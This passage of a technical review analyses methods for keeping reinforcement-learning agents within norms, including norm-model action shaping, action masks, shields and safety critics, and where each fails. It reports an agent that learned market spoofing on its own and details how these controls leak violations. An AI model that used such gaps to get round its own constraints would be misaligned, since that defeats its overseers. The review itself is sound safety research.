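| No norm model | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| CMPS (threshold) | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Soft shaping | 2.42 | 3.08 | 0.79 |
| Threshold with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |

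CMPS cut Immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its tables. The higher figure probably comes from dividing the drop from 3.13 to 1.90 by 1.90 instead of 3.13. The text also reports that Immorality fell in 23 of the 25 games, but the game-by-game results show that it fell in 22 and rose in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*.

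The reduction varied widely between games. Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. Those two games account for about half of the total reduction, and across the other 23 games Immorality fell by about 26%. The agents made no progress in *Starcross*, so shaping could not reduce their progress there.

An agent can lower its Immorality by doing less. To rule this out for CMPS, the researchers calculated how the ordinary agent would have scored if they had stopped its episodes early. CMPS did better than early stopping at every cutoff. It also had lower Immorality throughout training, as expected from a method that doesn't wait for the agent to learn from its violations.

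### Why a threshold beat the raw score

Soft shaping had more Immorality than CMPS in 18 games, less in five and the same in two, even though it uses the raw score, which carries more information than a yes or no. In *Deadline* its Immorality was 6.26, worse than the 4.52 of the agent with no norm model.

With a strength of 10, small differences between classifier scores can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose the agent can ask the pharmacist a question, worth 5, or ring the bell, worth 6. Both actions are harmless, but the classifier scores them 0.05 and 0.30. Soft shaping lowers the values to 4.5 and 3, so the agent asks the question instead of ringing the bell, even though it has no moral reason to. The threshold rule would change neither value, because both scores are below 0.39. This kind of noise probably explains why soft shaping lost progress.

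Soft shaping is also more lenient with real violations. The soft rule lowers the value of a theft that scores 0.5 by 5 points, while the threshold lowers it by the full 10. However, Hendrycks and colleagues used a strength of 10 in all their experiments, and a stronger soft penalty would have punished thefts more but added more noise. If the norm model were more accurate, so that middling scores reflected real doubt, the raw score might well be the better choice.

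### What the oracle adds

The oracle version used the same rule and strength and changed only the source of the labels. Its Immorality of 0.13 is 96% below the baseline, so subtracting 10 points from an action's value when the agent chooses is an effective way to stop these agents from doing what the norm model flags. Almost all of the remaining Immorality under CMPS comes from what the classifier failed to flag. The classifier scored a random immoral command higher than a random acceptable one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

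Correct labels are not the oracle's only advantage. *Patronus*, a later study by Sagar on the same benchmark, describes the oracle as scoring the state that each candidate action leads to. If opening a valve causes a flood, the classifier receives only the text "I open the valve", while the oracle's score accounts for the flood. A classifier that judged every sentence perfectly would therefore still fall short of 0.13.

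The oracle agent did less harm per point of progress than the human experts (0.04 against 0.14). But the experts finished the games, while the agent completed 3.5% of what was left. Later puzzles may require a theft or a killing, and a strict ban on such acts could stop an agent from solving them.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Al Nahian and colleagues built their policy-shaping agent, GG-shaped, on a network that produces one raw number per action, called a logit. A formula then converts the logits into probabilities, with higher logits getting higher probabilities. GG-shaped multiplies each logit by the classifier's margin, the same difference between its two outputs that GG-mix applies to the reward:

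$$L'_a = L_a \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

Multiplying an action's logit by a negative margin works as intended when the logit is positive. A logit of 2 with a margin of −2 becomes −4, and the agent avoids the action. But a negative logit times a negative margin is positive, so disapproval makes the action more attractive.

| | Logit | Margin | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
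|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −2 | 1.5 | −3 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Steal | −1 | −2 | 2 | 73% | 99.3% |

The result also depends on the logits' overall level, which should be irrelevant. Adding 3 to both logits makes them 1 and 2, which gives the same probabilities before shaping. But after multiplication they become 1.5 and −4, and the probability of stealing drops to 0.4%. Subtraction avoids both problems, because it lowers a disapproved action's logit whatever its starting value. The agents were trained with the multiplier in place, so the network may have learned logits that it distorted little, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

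GG-shaped nevertheless performed far more altruistic acts in Clerk World than any other agent. Unlike the two reward-based methods, shaping the choice of action works without a reward to multiply, as long as the action is available. This lowered the agent's task score to about 40% of the highest observed.

Some of that loss may have been unrelated to kindness, because the classifier rated walking in each of the four compass directions as slightly more non-normative than normative, and a clerk has to walk to find forms.

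The wording of descriptions also caused problems in Superhero World. GG-shaped preferred the peaceful route but followed it less consistently than the agents with a multiplied reward. The classifier misjudged some descriptions, so the same action could move up the ranking at one step and down at the next. An agent that shapes its choice acts on whichever description it has just drawn, while the reward-based agents learned from many steps, which averages out some of the errors.

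*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) compared the two entry points using a much more accurate detector. Spoofing means placing stock orders intending to cancel them, so that other traders react to demand that isn't there. In a simulated market, an agent trained only for profit learned to spoof on its own. Byrd's detector examined the last 20 orders and gave a score from 0 to 1. One agent multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus that score, and the other multiplied its action values by the same factor when choosing an action.

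| Agent | Mean daily profit | Mean detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for profit only | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Shaped reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Shaped choice | $21,871 | 0.043 |

Shaping the choice did slightly better on both measures, but the same detector was used to steer the agents and to evaluate them. The formula shares part of GG-shaped's flaw, since it can raise a negative value. For example, if an action has a value of −5 and the detector scores it 0.9, its value rises to −0.5.

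### Shaping the choice or the learning target

The target of each Q-learning update includes the value of the best next action. A designer who lowers action values has to decide whether to use the lowered values in that target too. The formula for $Q'$ doesn't specify this, and the choice affects where the agent goes.

Suppose the agent is in the street, its discount factor is 0.9, and going to a more distant pharmacy is worth 5.8. If shaping affects only the choice of action, Q-learning still uses the original values in its target. Theft, worth 8, is then the best action inside the nearby shop, so entering appears to be worth 7.2. The agent enters, finds the theft blocked and pays, so entering was really worth only 5.4. It keeps making this mistake because Q-learning estimates values for an agent that steals. SARSA, the algorithm Knox and Stone used, avoids the problem by learning from the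 action the agent actually takes next.

If the lowered values enter the target as well, the best action inside is paying, and going in is worth 5.4. The agent chooses the distant pharmacy. In symbols, and leaving out chance, the estimates settle where

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a')$$

Subtracting $\lambda n(s,a)$ from both sides gives

$$Q'(s,a) = \big(r - \lambda\, n(s,a)\big) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a')$$

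This is the equation for an agent trained with a reward penalty of $\lambda n$. The two methods are therefore equivalent once learning is complete, but early on the shaped agent can take a penalty into account before incurring one.

Whether the agent shapes only its choice or also its target matters most when a situation offers no decent option. In a shop with no till, for example, the agent might only be able to steal or break the cabinet. Shaping only the choice lowers both actions by 10, so the agent still steals. It also still values going in at 7.2, so it will come back. With a shaped target, the best option inside is worth −2 and going in is worth −1.8, so the agent stays away. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the oracle agent's few remaining violations to situations it couldn't avoid. An agent that also shaped its target might have learned not to get into some of those situations.

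A third, similar variant is Knox and Stone's "Q augmentation", which uses the adjusted value everywhere, including in the old estimate that each update corrects. Learning then pulls $Q'$ itself towards the true task value. If theft starts with an adjusted value of −2, each theft the agent tries raises that value until it is back at 8. The penalty is cancelled, much as it is by the refund that comes with a potential. This does no harm when the adjustment is only a hint, but a norm penalty needs to last.

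CMPS appears to shape only the choice of action. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they combine the classifier with standard Q-learning, and their appendix gives the usual learning rule without a penalty. Sagar also describes CMPS as acting on action selection. But Hendrycks and colleagues never state outright which values go into the target. GG-shaped clearly leaves the reward in its learning rule unshaped.

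Knox and Stone's results favour shaping only the agent's choice of action, but their only measure of success was task reward. Keeping the norm score out of the learned values also lets a designer replace a faulty norm model without retraining the agent's estimates of the task, but the agent then doesn't plan around its restrictions.

### More than one kind of wrong

A single norm score can't separate cruelty from disloyalty. *Patronus* replaces it with five scores from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm. The adjustment is a weighted sum:

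$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \sum_{i} w_i\,(\text{vice}_i - \text{virtue}_i), \qquad \lambda = 10$$

With equal weights of 0.2, one vice subtracts 2 points and one virtue adds 2. The penalty is much weaker than in CMPS, despite the same $\lambda$. A virtue can also offset a vice, so an act that is both caring and deceitful loses nothing. Changing the weights gives the agent a different moral profile. Sagar took three profiles from surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The agent with the liberal profile, which gives care the most weight, did the least harm (0.79, against 0.88 for the conservative one).

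A language model, Qwen3-14B, labeled events that the benchmark's annotators had already marked. Sagar checked 150 of the labels and fully agreed with 71%. In *Enchanter*, the model labeled the game's warnings about danger as care, which gave agents a bonus for walking into danger. With that game excluded, the agent with equal weights made similar progress to the agent with no norm model and committed about a third as many vices for each percent of progress (0.02 against 0.06). The agent knows from the labels which actions lead to a marked event before it acts, so the fair comparison is with the single-score oracle, which Sagar didn't run. Sagar also used the same labels to measure the result.

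In Sagar's test, CMPS committed slightly more vices for each per cent of progress than the agent with no norm model (0.07 against 0.06) and completed less of the games. The choice of games partly explains this, because CMPS had reduced Immorality in the same five games by only about 16% in the 2021 results.

The profiles in *Patronus* come from group averages. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* presents HuMAL, an algorithm that learns an individual's values from a small amount of their feedback, and tests it on Jiminy Cricket as well.

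## What happens when disapproved actions are removed?

An action mask removes disapproved actions from the agent's list, whereas lowering an action's value leaves it on the list, where a large enough reward can still make it the best choice. In the pharmacy, a mask with a threshold of 0.5 removes the theft (A, scored 0.9) but also the emergency cabinet (C, scored 0.6), so the agent can only wait and pay (B). The agent couldn't open the cabinet even if the patient were dying and opening it were worth 1,000 points.

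### How a mask changes the policy

Let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if an action's norm score is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The masked policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, m(s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, m(s,b)}$$

Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total makes them add up to one. The agent in the example would steal 67% of the time, break the cabinet 24% of the time and pay 9% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 removes both stealing and breaking the cabinet, so the agent always pays. A threshold of 0.7 removes only stealing, so the agent breaks the cabinet 73% of the time and pays 27% of the time. The higher threshold suits this case, but it also lets through every real violation that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

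In a neural network, programmers usually build the mask by replacing the logit of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proved that this method is compatible with policy gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly instead of learning action values. Game-playing agents had already been using it without a proof.

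A policy gradient method makes an action more likely after it has turned out well. Calculating the adjustment requires probabilities that change smoothly with the network's parameters. In any given state, a mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are smooth, so the resulting gradient is correct for the masked policy.

Huang and Ontañón give an example with four equally likely actions and a reward of 1. If the agent picks the first action, the ordinary update to the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the third action masked, the update is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The third logit does not change, so the agent learns nothing about whether the masked action is good or bad.

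The proof requires the update to use the masked probabilities too. When Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of action and updated with the original probabilities, the policy changed much more abruptly during training. On their largest map, this agent needed 49% of the training time to master the task, compared with 18% when the update also used the masked probabilities.

### Masks compared with penalties

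These experiments used μRTS, a small strategy game in which the agent earns a point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it home. Most possible commands are invalid, for example because they address an empty square. On the largest map, a randomly chosen square has a 2 in 576 chance of containing a unit the agent can command. One group of agents had a mask that removed most invalid commands, and others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid command. The table shows the average points per game at the end of training.

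| Map size | Mask | Best penalty | Mask taken away after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the size of the penalty mattered. Agents that lost a full point for each invalid command stopped issuing them but also earned nothing.

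A norm mask is unlikely to have such a large advantage. Invalid commands achieve nothing, so masking them doesn't hold the agent back, but a norm mask that blocks stealing the medicine removes the fastest way to finish the errand. The μRTS mask also came from the game's own rules and made no mistakes, while a learned norm model can misjudge actions.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a reason agents struggle without masks that does matter for norms. An agent that keeps failing with an action in familiar states becomes less likely to try it anywhere, because the same network parameters serve all states. Under certain conditions, the action's probability in states the agent has not yet visited shrinks exponentially with training. In the dungeon game Craftax, the command to descend a staircase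 works only on a staircase. Without a mask, its probability on a staircase fell from about 2% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. The agent later recovered, and the strongest type of network finished with a score of 43.9, compared with 45.6 with a mask.

Smashing glass is wrong almost everywhere but right at an emergency cabinet. An agent penalised for it elsewhere may have almost stopped trying it by the time it reaches the cabinet. Masking disapproved actions avoids this problem only if the norm model classifies breaking the cabinet's glass as acceptable.

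### Why the mask must also apply to future values

In Q-learning, the designer has to decide whether the mask also applies to the best next action in the learning target, the same decision that arises with lowered action values. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, argue that it must. Their update considers only the actions left on the next state's list, $\mathcal{A}'(s')$:

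$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}'(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Masking forbidden actions only when the agent chooses can lead it to a worse permitted outcome. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The upper road leads to a forbidden route worth 3 and a permitted one worth 1, and the lower road leads to a permitted route worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning assigns the upper road a value of 3. Nothing forbids the first step, so the agent goes up, finds the best route blocked and settles for 1. If the mask also applies to the Q-learning update target, the upper road is worth only 1, and the agent takes the lower road for 2.

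In a motorway simulation, masking the target as well as the choice made a large difference. The agent could keep its lane or move left or right, and it earned more reward the closer it drove to a desired speed. It had to avoid unsafe lane changes, keep right when there was room and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. With a mask on the choice alone, the agent didn't change lanes in any of ten training runs. With the mask in the target as well, it drove close to the desired speed and was the only agent to satisfy every constraint at every step. All the agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions, so better exploration can't explain the result.

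An agent trained by policy gradients with its mask on doesn't need this correction, because it learns from the returns of its masked behaviour, which never include a reward for a forbidden action.

### When every action is flagged

In the shop with no till, stealing and breaking the cabinet both score above 0.5, so the mask removes every action and the formula divides zero by zero. In code, however, both logits become $-10^8$, which makes the two actions equally likely, and the agent steals half the time. A masked agent therefore needs a rule for when every action is masked.

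One option is a default action that is always allowed. Kalweit and colleagues treat driving straight ahead as always safe, and *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that switches to adaptive cruise control when no safe lane change remains. Such a default works only if doing nothing is harmless. The pharmacy agent could leave the shop, but that would cause harm if the patient will die without the medicine.

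Another option is to allow only the least bad action, which in this shop is breaking the cabinet. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses this rule. The paper takes up the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should relate to people as a mother does to her child. In Balogh's simulated world, a network has its own task but must also bring water to thirsty people, and the water is sometimes poisoned.

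The least-bad rule needs a more accurate norm model than the threshold does. Converted to norm scores, Balogh's correct values are 0 for a harmless action, 0.8 for leaving someone thirsty and 1 for poisoning them. An error below 0.3 can't move any of these across a threshold of 0.5. But if the model scores thirst at 0.99 and poisoning at 0.71, both errors are below 0.3 and the agent chooses the poison. Balogh's guarantee for the least-bad rule therefore requires every error to be below 0.1.

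A system can also hand the decision to a person, or use a shield that looks ahead and blocks the step leading into such a state. If the learning target includes the mask, the designer can give such states a very low value so that the agent avoids them.

### When a large penalty can replace a mask

Balogh also works out when subtracting a fixed amount from the value of every forbidden action has the same effect as removing it. Suppose all action values lie between $-M$ and $M$, the penalty is $c$, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value. In the worst case, a forbidden action is worth $M$ before the penalty and the best permitted one is worth $-M$. The permitted action wins if

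$$M - c < -M, \qquad \text{that is, if } c > 2M$$

With a penalty of exactly $2M$, the two can tie. The penalty of 10 in the Jiminy Cricket experiments therefore guarantees a ban only if every action value is strictly between −5 and 5.

As Alcaraz objected, no finite penalty is enough if the values have no upper limit. In one of Balogh's comparisons, helping someone is worth 3 points. With a penalty of 10, the agent neglects the person once its own task is worth more than 13 points, and with a penalty of 1,000, once the task is worth more than 1,003. Multiplying a forbidden action's value by a small positive number fails in the same way. When Balogh halved the value, a single reward above 36 points was enough to make the harmful action worthwhile. When he multiplied it by a millionth, the reward had to exceed 34 million.

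Balogh proves that if the values of permitted actions stay unchanged and the agent's own values can be arbitrarily large, the only reliable adjustment is to set the value of every forbidden action to minus infinity, which is a mask. A designer who is willing to change the values of permitted actions can avoid infinities. An S-shaped function $\sigma$ maps all numbers to between 0 and 1 and preserves their order. If forbidden actions get $\sigma(Q)$ and permitted ones get $1 + \sigma(Q)$, every permitted action ranks above every forbidden one. In the pharmacy, paying gets about 2 and the other two options get about 1.

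This works only for an agent that always takes the top action. An agent that chooses its actions at random, as CALM does, would still steal or break the cabinet about 42% of the time with a one-point lead.

The proof takes the set of permitted actions as given, so it does not protect against a faulty norm model. A penalty large enough to act as a mask blocks the cabinet just as firmly.

### GALAD

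In GALAD, Ammanabrolu and colleagues had the norm model influence the agent earlier, when commands are proposed. Running the full Delphi at every step would have taken too much compute, so they used it only to train the command generator, a version of GPT-2 about a hundred times smaller than Delphi.

The training data came from two collections of game transcripts, one of people playing more than 500 games and one of programs playing 31 games perfectly. None of these games were in the test set. Each example pairs a situation $c$ with the command $a$ that followed. Ordinary training makes the generator more likely to produce that command, and GALAD scales the strength of each lesson by Delphi's judgement:

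$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad} \mid c, a)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}$ is the usual training loss and $\lambda$ is a constant. If Delphi gives a command a 90% probability of being bad, the example has a tenth of its normal weight.

With enough data, the generator would propose each command in proportion to how often players used it, multiplied by that weight. Suppose players in a scene like the pharmacy took the medicine 50% of the time, broke the cabinet 20% of the time and paid 30% of the time. If Delphi's probabilities match the norm scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the generator proposes these commands 12.5%, 20% and 67.5% of the time. GALAD draws 40 commands at each step, so taking the medicine would still almost certainly appear among them. The sampling method drops the least likely wordings, but this helps only with commands that are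 already rare. GALAD then chooses from the list by task value alone, even if the list includes bad commands.

GALAD also computes its Q-learning target using only the commands that the generator proposes for the next state, so it meets Kalweit and colleagues' condition and doesn't plan around commands it will never be offered.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested the agents on the 25 Jiminy Cricket games, with five runs from each starting point. Their harmfulness score includes harm to the agent itself. CMPS+ is CMPS with a generator trained on GALAD's data but without Delphi's weights.

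| Agent | Harmfulness | Completion (%) | Harm per point of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM (no norm model) | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| CMPS+ | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD with reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD with oracle shaping | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |
| GALAD trained to prefer bad commands | 2.20 | 3.49 | 0.63 |

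GALAD made more progress than CMPS and did 15% less harm. The paper reports a 25% reduction in harmful behaviour, but that figure matches the drop in harm per point of completion. GALAD also did 42% less harm than CMPS+, which learned from the same transcripts. The agent trained to prefer bad commands completed less than GALAD, so avoiding harm didn't reduce progress in these early stretches of the games.

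It is less clear that the generator is the best place to apply a norm score. GALAD learned from the full Delphi, while CMPS and CMPS+ used a much smaller RoBERTa classifier. Nobody ran the full Delphi as a policy shaper on an ordinary generator, so some of GALAD's advantage may come from its better norm model.

GALAD takes less compute to run because it needs no norm model after the generator is trained. Shaping with even a small version of Delphi made the agent up to five times slower. But correcting one of Delphi's mistakes in GALAD means retraining the generator.

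### Did extra shaping make GALAD worse?

GALAD did best without further shaping. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that reward and policy shaping create a difficult "dual optimization" problem, in which the task and the norms conflict and add noise to training. The ablations only weakly support this explanation.

The oracle version is the clearest evidence that combining the two methods isn't itself the problem. It used the same kind of policy shaping with correct labels, and harmfulness fell from 1.26 to 0.45. Policy shaping also leaves the reward unchanged, so it doesn't give the agent a second objective. It reduced progress by about the same amount with either source of labels (to 3.54 and 3.52, from 3.76 without it), perhaps because some useful commands are harmful.

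The increase in harm from ordinary policy shaping was only 0.07, while the agents' overall results had standard deviations of up to 0.1. The added shaper was also a weaker model than the one used to train the generator, with under 1 billion parameters instead of 11 billion. Training with the full Delphi had already made the worst commands rare, so a larger share of the commands flagged by the smaller model may have been false alarms.

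The reward penalty cut completion by 35% and raised harmfulness to 1.53. But its weight was 10, compared with the 0.5 that had barely reduced progress in the original Jiminy Cricket experiments. The penalty was proportional to the norm score, so a harmless command with a score of 0.1 would lose a whole point every time. Noise on that scale can easily outweigh the task reward. The results also varied widely between games, with completion falling from 9.98 to 2.27 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and rising from 1.61 to 5.40 in *Trinity*. Noise in training is therefore a plausible cause, but an oversized penalty from a weaker judge would explain the worse results without any general conflict between the two goals.

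### Masks learned during training

GALAD's command filter was fixed before the agent started to play, but more recent systems learn the mask alongside the task. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their Craftax agents with the game's true mask and had the same network predict which actions were valid. At test time, they replaced the true mask with these predictions, using a threshold of 0.5. The agent scored 43.2, compared with 48.8 when it kept the true mask. When they removed the mask from an agent that had trained with one but never learned to predict it, its score fell from 45.6 to −0.9.

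Some errors in a learned mask matter more than others. A standard training method that treated errors on all actions alike reached only 21.2 with predicted masks. The successful version gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. Zabounidis and colleagues advise particular care with actions that are rarely valid but essential when they are. Breaking an emergency cabinet also fits that description.

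Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine a neural network with written rules. Each action has a precondition, such as "this number is not already in the row or column" in Sudoku. The network learns to translate the raw state, which may be an image, into the facts needed to check these preconditions, and the system masks every action whose precondition fails. The training signal shows only whether a move broke a rule, not which facts the network got wrong.

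On 5 × 5 Sudoku, Han and colleagues' agent broke a rule in 4.3% of episodes at the end of training, compared with 18.3% for an earlier method with a softer learned mask and 100% for an agent trained with a penalty for violations. Their agent committed more violations at the start of training, while its mask was still unreliable. In the pharmacy, if an exception for emergencies were written down, the network would only have to recognise an emergency. But Han and colleagues tested only puzzles, whose rules are complete and undisputed.

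Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study agents that learn a mask by trial and error. They argue against teaching the mask through penalties, which mix an exact signal about what is allowed with a noisy one about reward. Their agent instead classifies each action as certainly valid, certainly invalid or still unknown. Every attempt reveals an exact validity score, and the agent never repeats a known mistake. If the score depends on $d$ features of the situation and action, the agent makes at most $d$ mistakes.

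People's moral judgements are not that exact, so a learned norm mask would probably need more attempts. The simplest algorithm also assumes that an unclassified action is allowed until experience rules it out. With norms, the agent would therefore have to commit a violation to learn that the action was forbidden.

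## Can a learned classifier serve as a safety shield?

An action mask built from a norm classifier evaluates each action separately. A shield also blocks actions that are harmless in themselves but leave the agent no acceptable way to continue, and in its original form it comes with a proof that the agent never commits a violation. A learned classifier can take the shield's place between the agent and the environment, but the proof no longer applies because it depends on correct rules and a correct model of the environment.

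### The original shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from a specification and an abstraction. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment. The abstraction is a simplified model that covers everything the environment might do next.

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent learns by trial and error how to save energy within those rules.

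The construction treats this as a game between the agent and an opponent who controls the environment. An algorithm marks every state that breaks the specification as lost. It then marks any state in which every action could lead to a lost one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to stay inside it:

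$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{shield}}(s) = \{\,a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ lies in } W\,\}$$

In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may flow in and none flow out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, but from 94 it could reach the forbidden 100. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, so a classifier that judged only the action would allow it.

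A shielded agent never reaches a lost state or runs out of permitted actions, because it starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there whatever the environment does, and every state in the region has at least one permitted action. The shield also interferes as little as possible, since every action it blocks could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. In a driving simulation, a shielded agent never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

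The proof assumes that:

- the specification covers everything that counts as a violation;
- each violation happens at a definite moment, as an overflow does;
- the abstraction includes everything the environment can do;
- the shield reads the relevant facts about the current state correctly;
- the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid violations.

A stuck valve would violate the third assumption. The construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so from then on the shield permits every action.

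### Masking, replacing and projecting

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts the methods into three groups. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Replacement and projection check the action after the agent chooses it. If it fails the check, replacement substitutes a safe action, while projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

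Projection suits numerical actions. If a driving agent chooses a 10-degree turn and anything above 7 degrees is unsafe, projection reduces the turn to 7 degrees. Krasowski and colleagues note that there may be no usable measure of distance between discrete actions. For text actions, similarity in wording can be misleading, because "take the medicine and pay" and "take the medicine and run" are worded similarly but are very different morally.

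A shield that replaces the agent's actions needs a substitute action, such as leaving the pharmacy whenever the agent tries to steal. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) points out that most shields use a fixed fallback or a random safe action, without considering how well the agent can do afterwards. The paper's shield simulates safe continuations and uses them to update the action values. In simple grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path.

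Replacement also complicates learning. If the shield turns every attempted theft into a payment and the agent credits the resulting reward to the theft, the agent learns that trying to steal works as well as paying. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the shield stays on permanently. The designer can also penalise each rejected attempt, which improved training when Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All the methods kept the agents safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

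That safety depended on a check that may reject a safe action but never passes an unsafe one. A norm classifier sometimes rejects safe actions and sometimes passes unsafe ones.

### Safety critics and recovery policies

When nobody has a reliable model of the environment, an agent can learn from experience which actions lead to trouble. A safety critic is a network that estimates the chance of a future violation if the agent takes a given action and then follows its current policy. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

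$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. The equation works like the one for action values, with violations in place of rewards. If a violation is certain three steps from now and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9, the estimated risk is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

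An earlier method by Srinivasan and colleagues used such a critic to reject risky actions and also trained the agent's policy to keep the estimated risk low. Recovery RL uses two policies instead. The task policy learns only from task reward. When the critic's risk estimate for its proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk takes over.

A critic needs examples of violations before it can learn to predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these in advance, for instance by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. In a task that involved lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, but without them the method did much worse. The task policy also had to be trained on the action it proposed rather than the one the recovery policy carried out. Otherwise it rarely completed the task,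 because it never learned what its own proposals led to.

Each method's score was its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one, so an agent with 99 successes and 9 violations would score 10. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high in a test with a surgical robot avoiding obstacles.

Violations still happened, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they did. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the agent out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a system could call a human supervisor at that point.

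In these tasks a violation was a physical event, such as hitting a wall or toppling a block. A critic for norms would have to learn from the norm model's verdicts. If the norm model never flags a certain kind of theft, the critic will learn that situations leading to it carry no risk.

### Simulating a few steps ahead

Another approach is to learn a world model, a network that predicts what happens after each action, and test the agent's plan in it. In latent shielding, the shield runs the agent's policy in a compressed version of the world model for about 15 steps and checks for violations. An earlier shield for Atari games used the game emulator itself, but in the worst case it had to search every possible path, which took a lot of computation even at five steps.

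*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes three changes to latent shielding. The network predicts a cost for each state instead of labelling it safe or unsafe, a separately trained safe policy serves as the fallback, and safety critics estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same ideas to look 30 steps ahead.

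Their shield simulates 512 continuations of each proposed action. The target is a 90% chance of no violation, with a margin of 9 percentage points added for error in the estimate, so the action goes ahead only if at least 99% of the simulations are free of violations. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action.

The table compares agents with and without this shield over 10 million training steps in five Atari games. Each result comes from a single run.

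| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield cut violations by 21% to 97%, but thousands remained in every game. One reason is that the world model, the critics and the safe policy all start untrained, so the shield offers little protection early on. In *Enduro*, two unshielded agents of a different type crashed less often than the shielded agent.

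The higher scores probably wouldn't carry over to norms. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the scores to the games, where avoiding violations also tends to help the player, but in the pharmacy, violating the norm is the fastest way to finish the errand.

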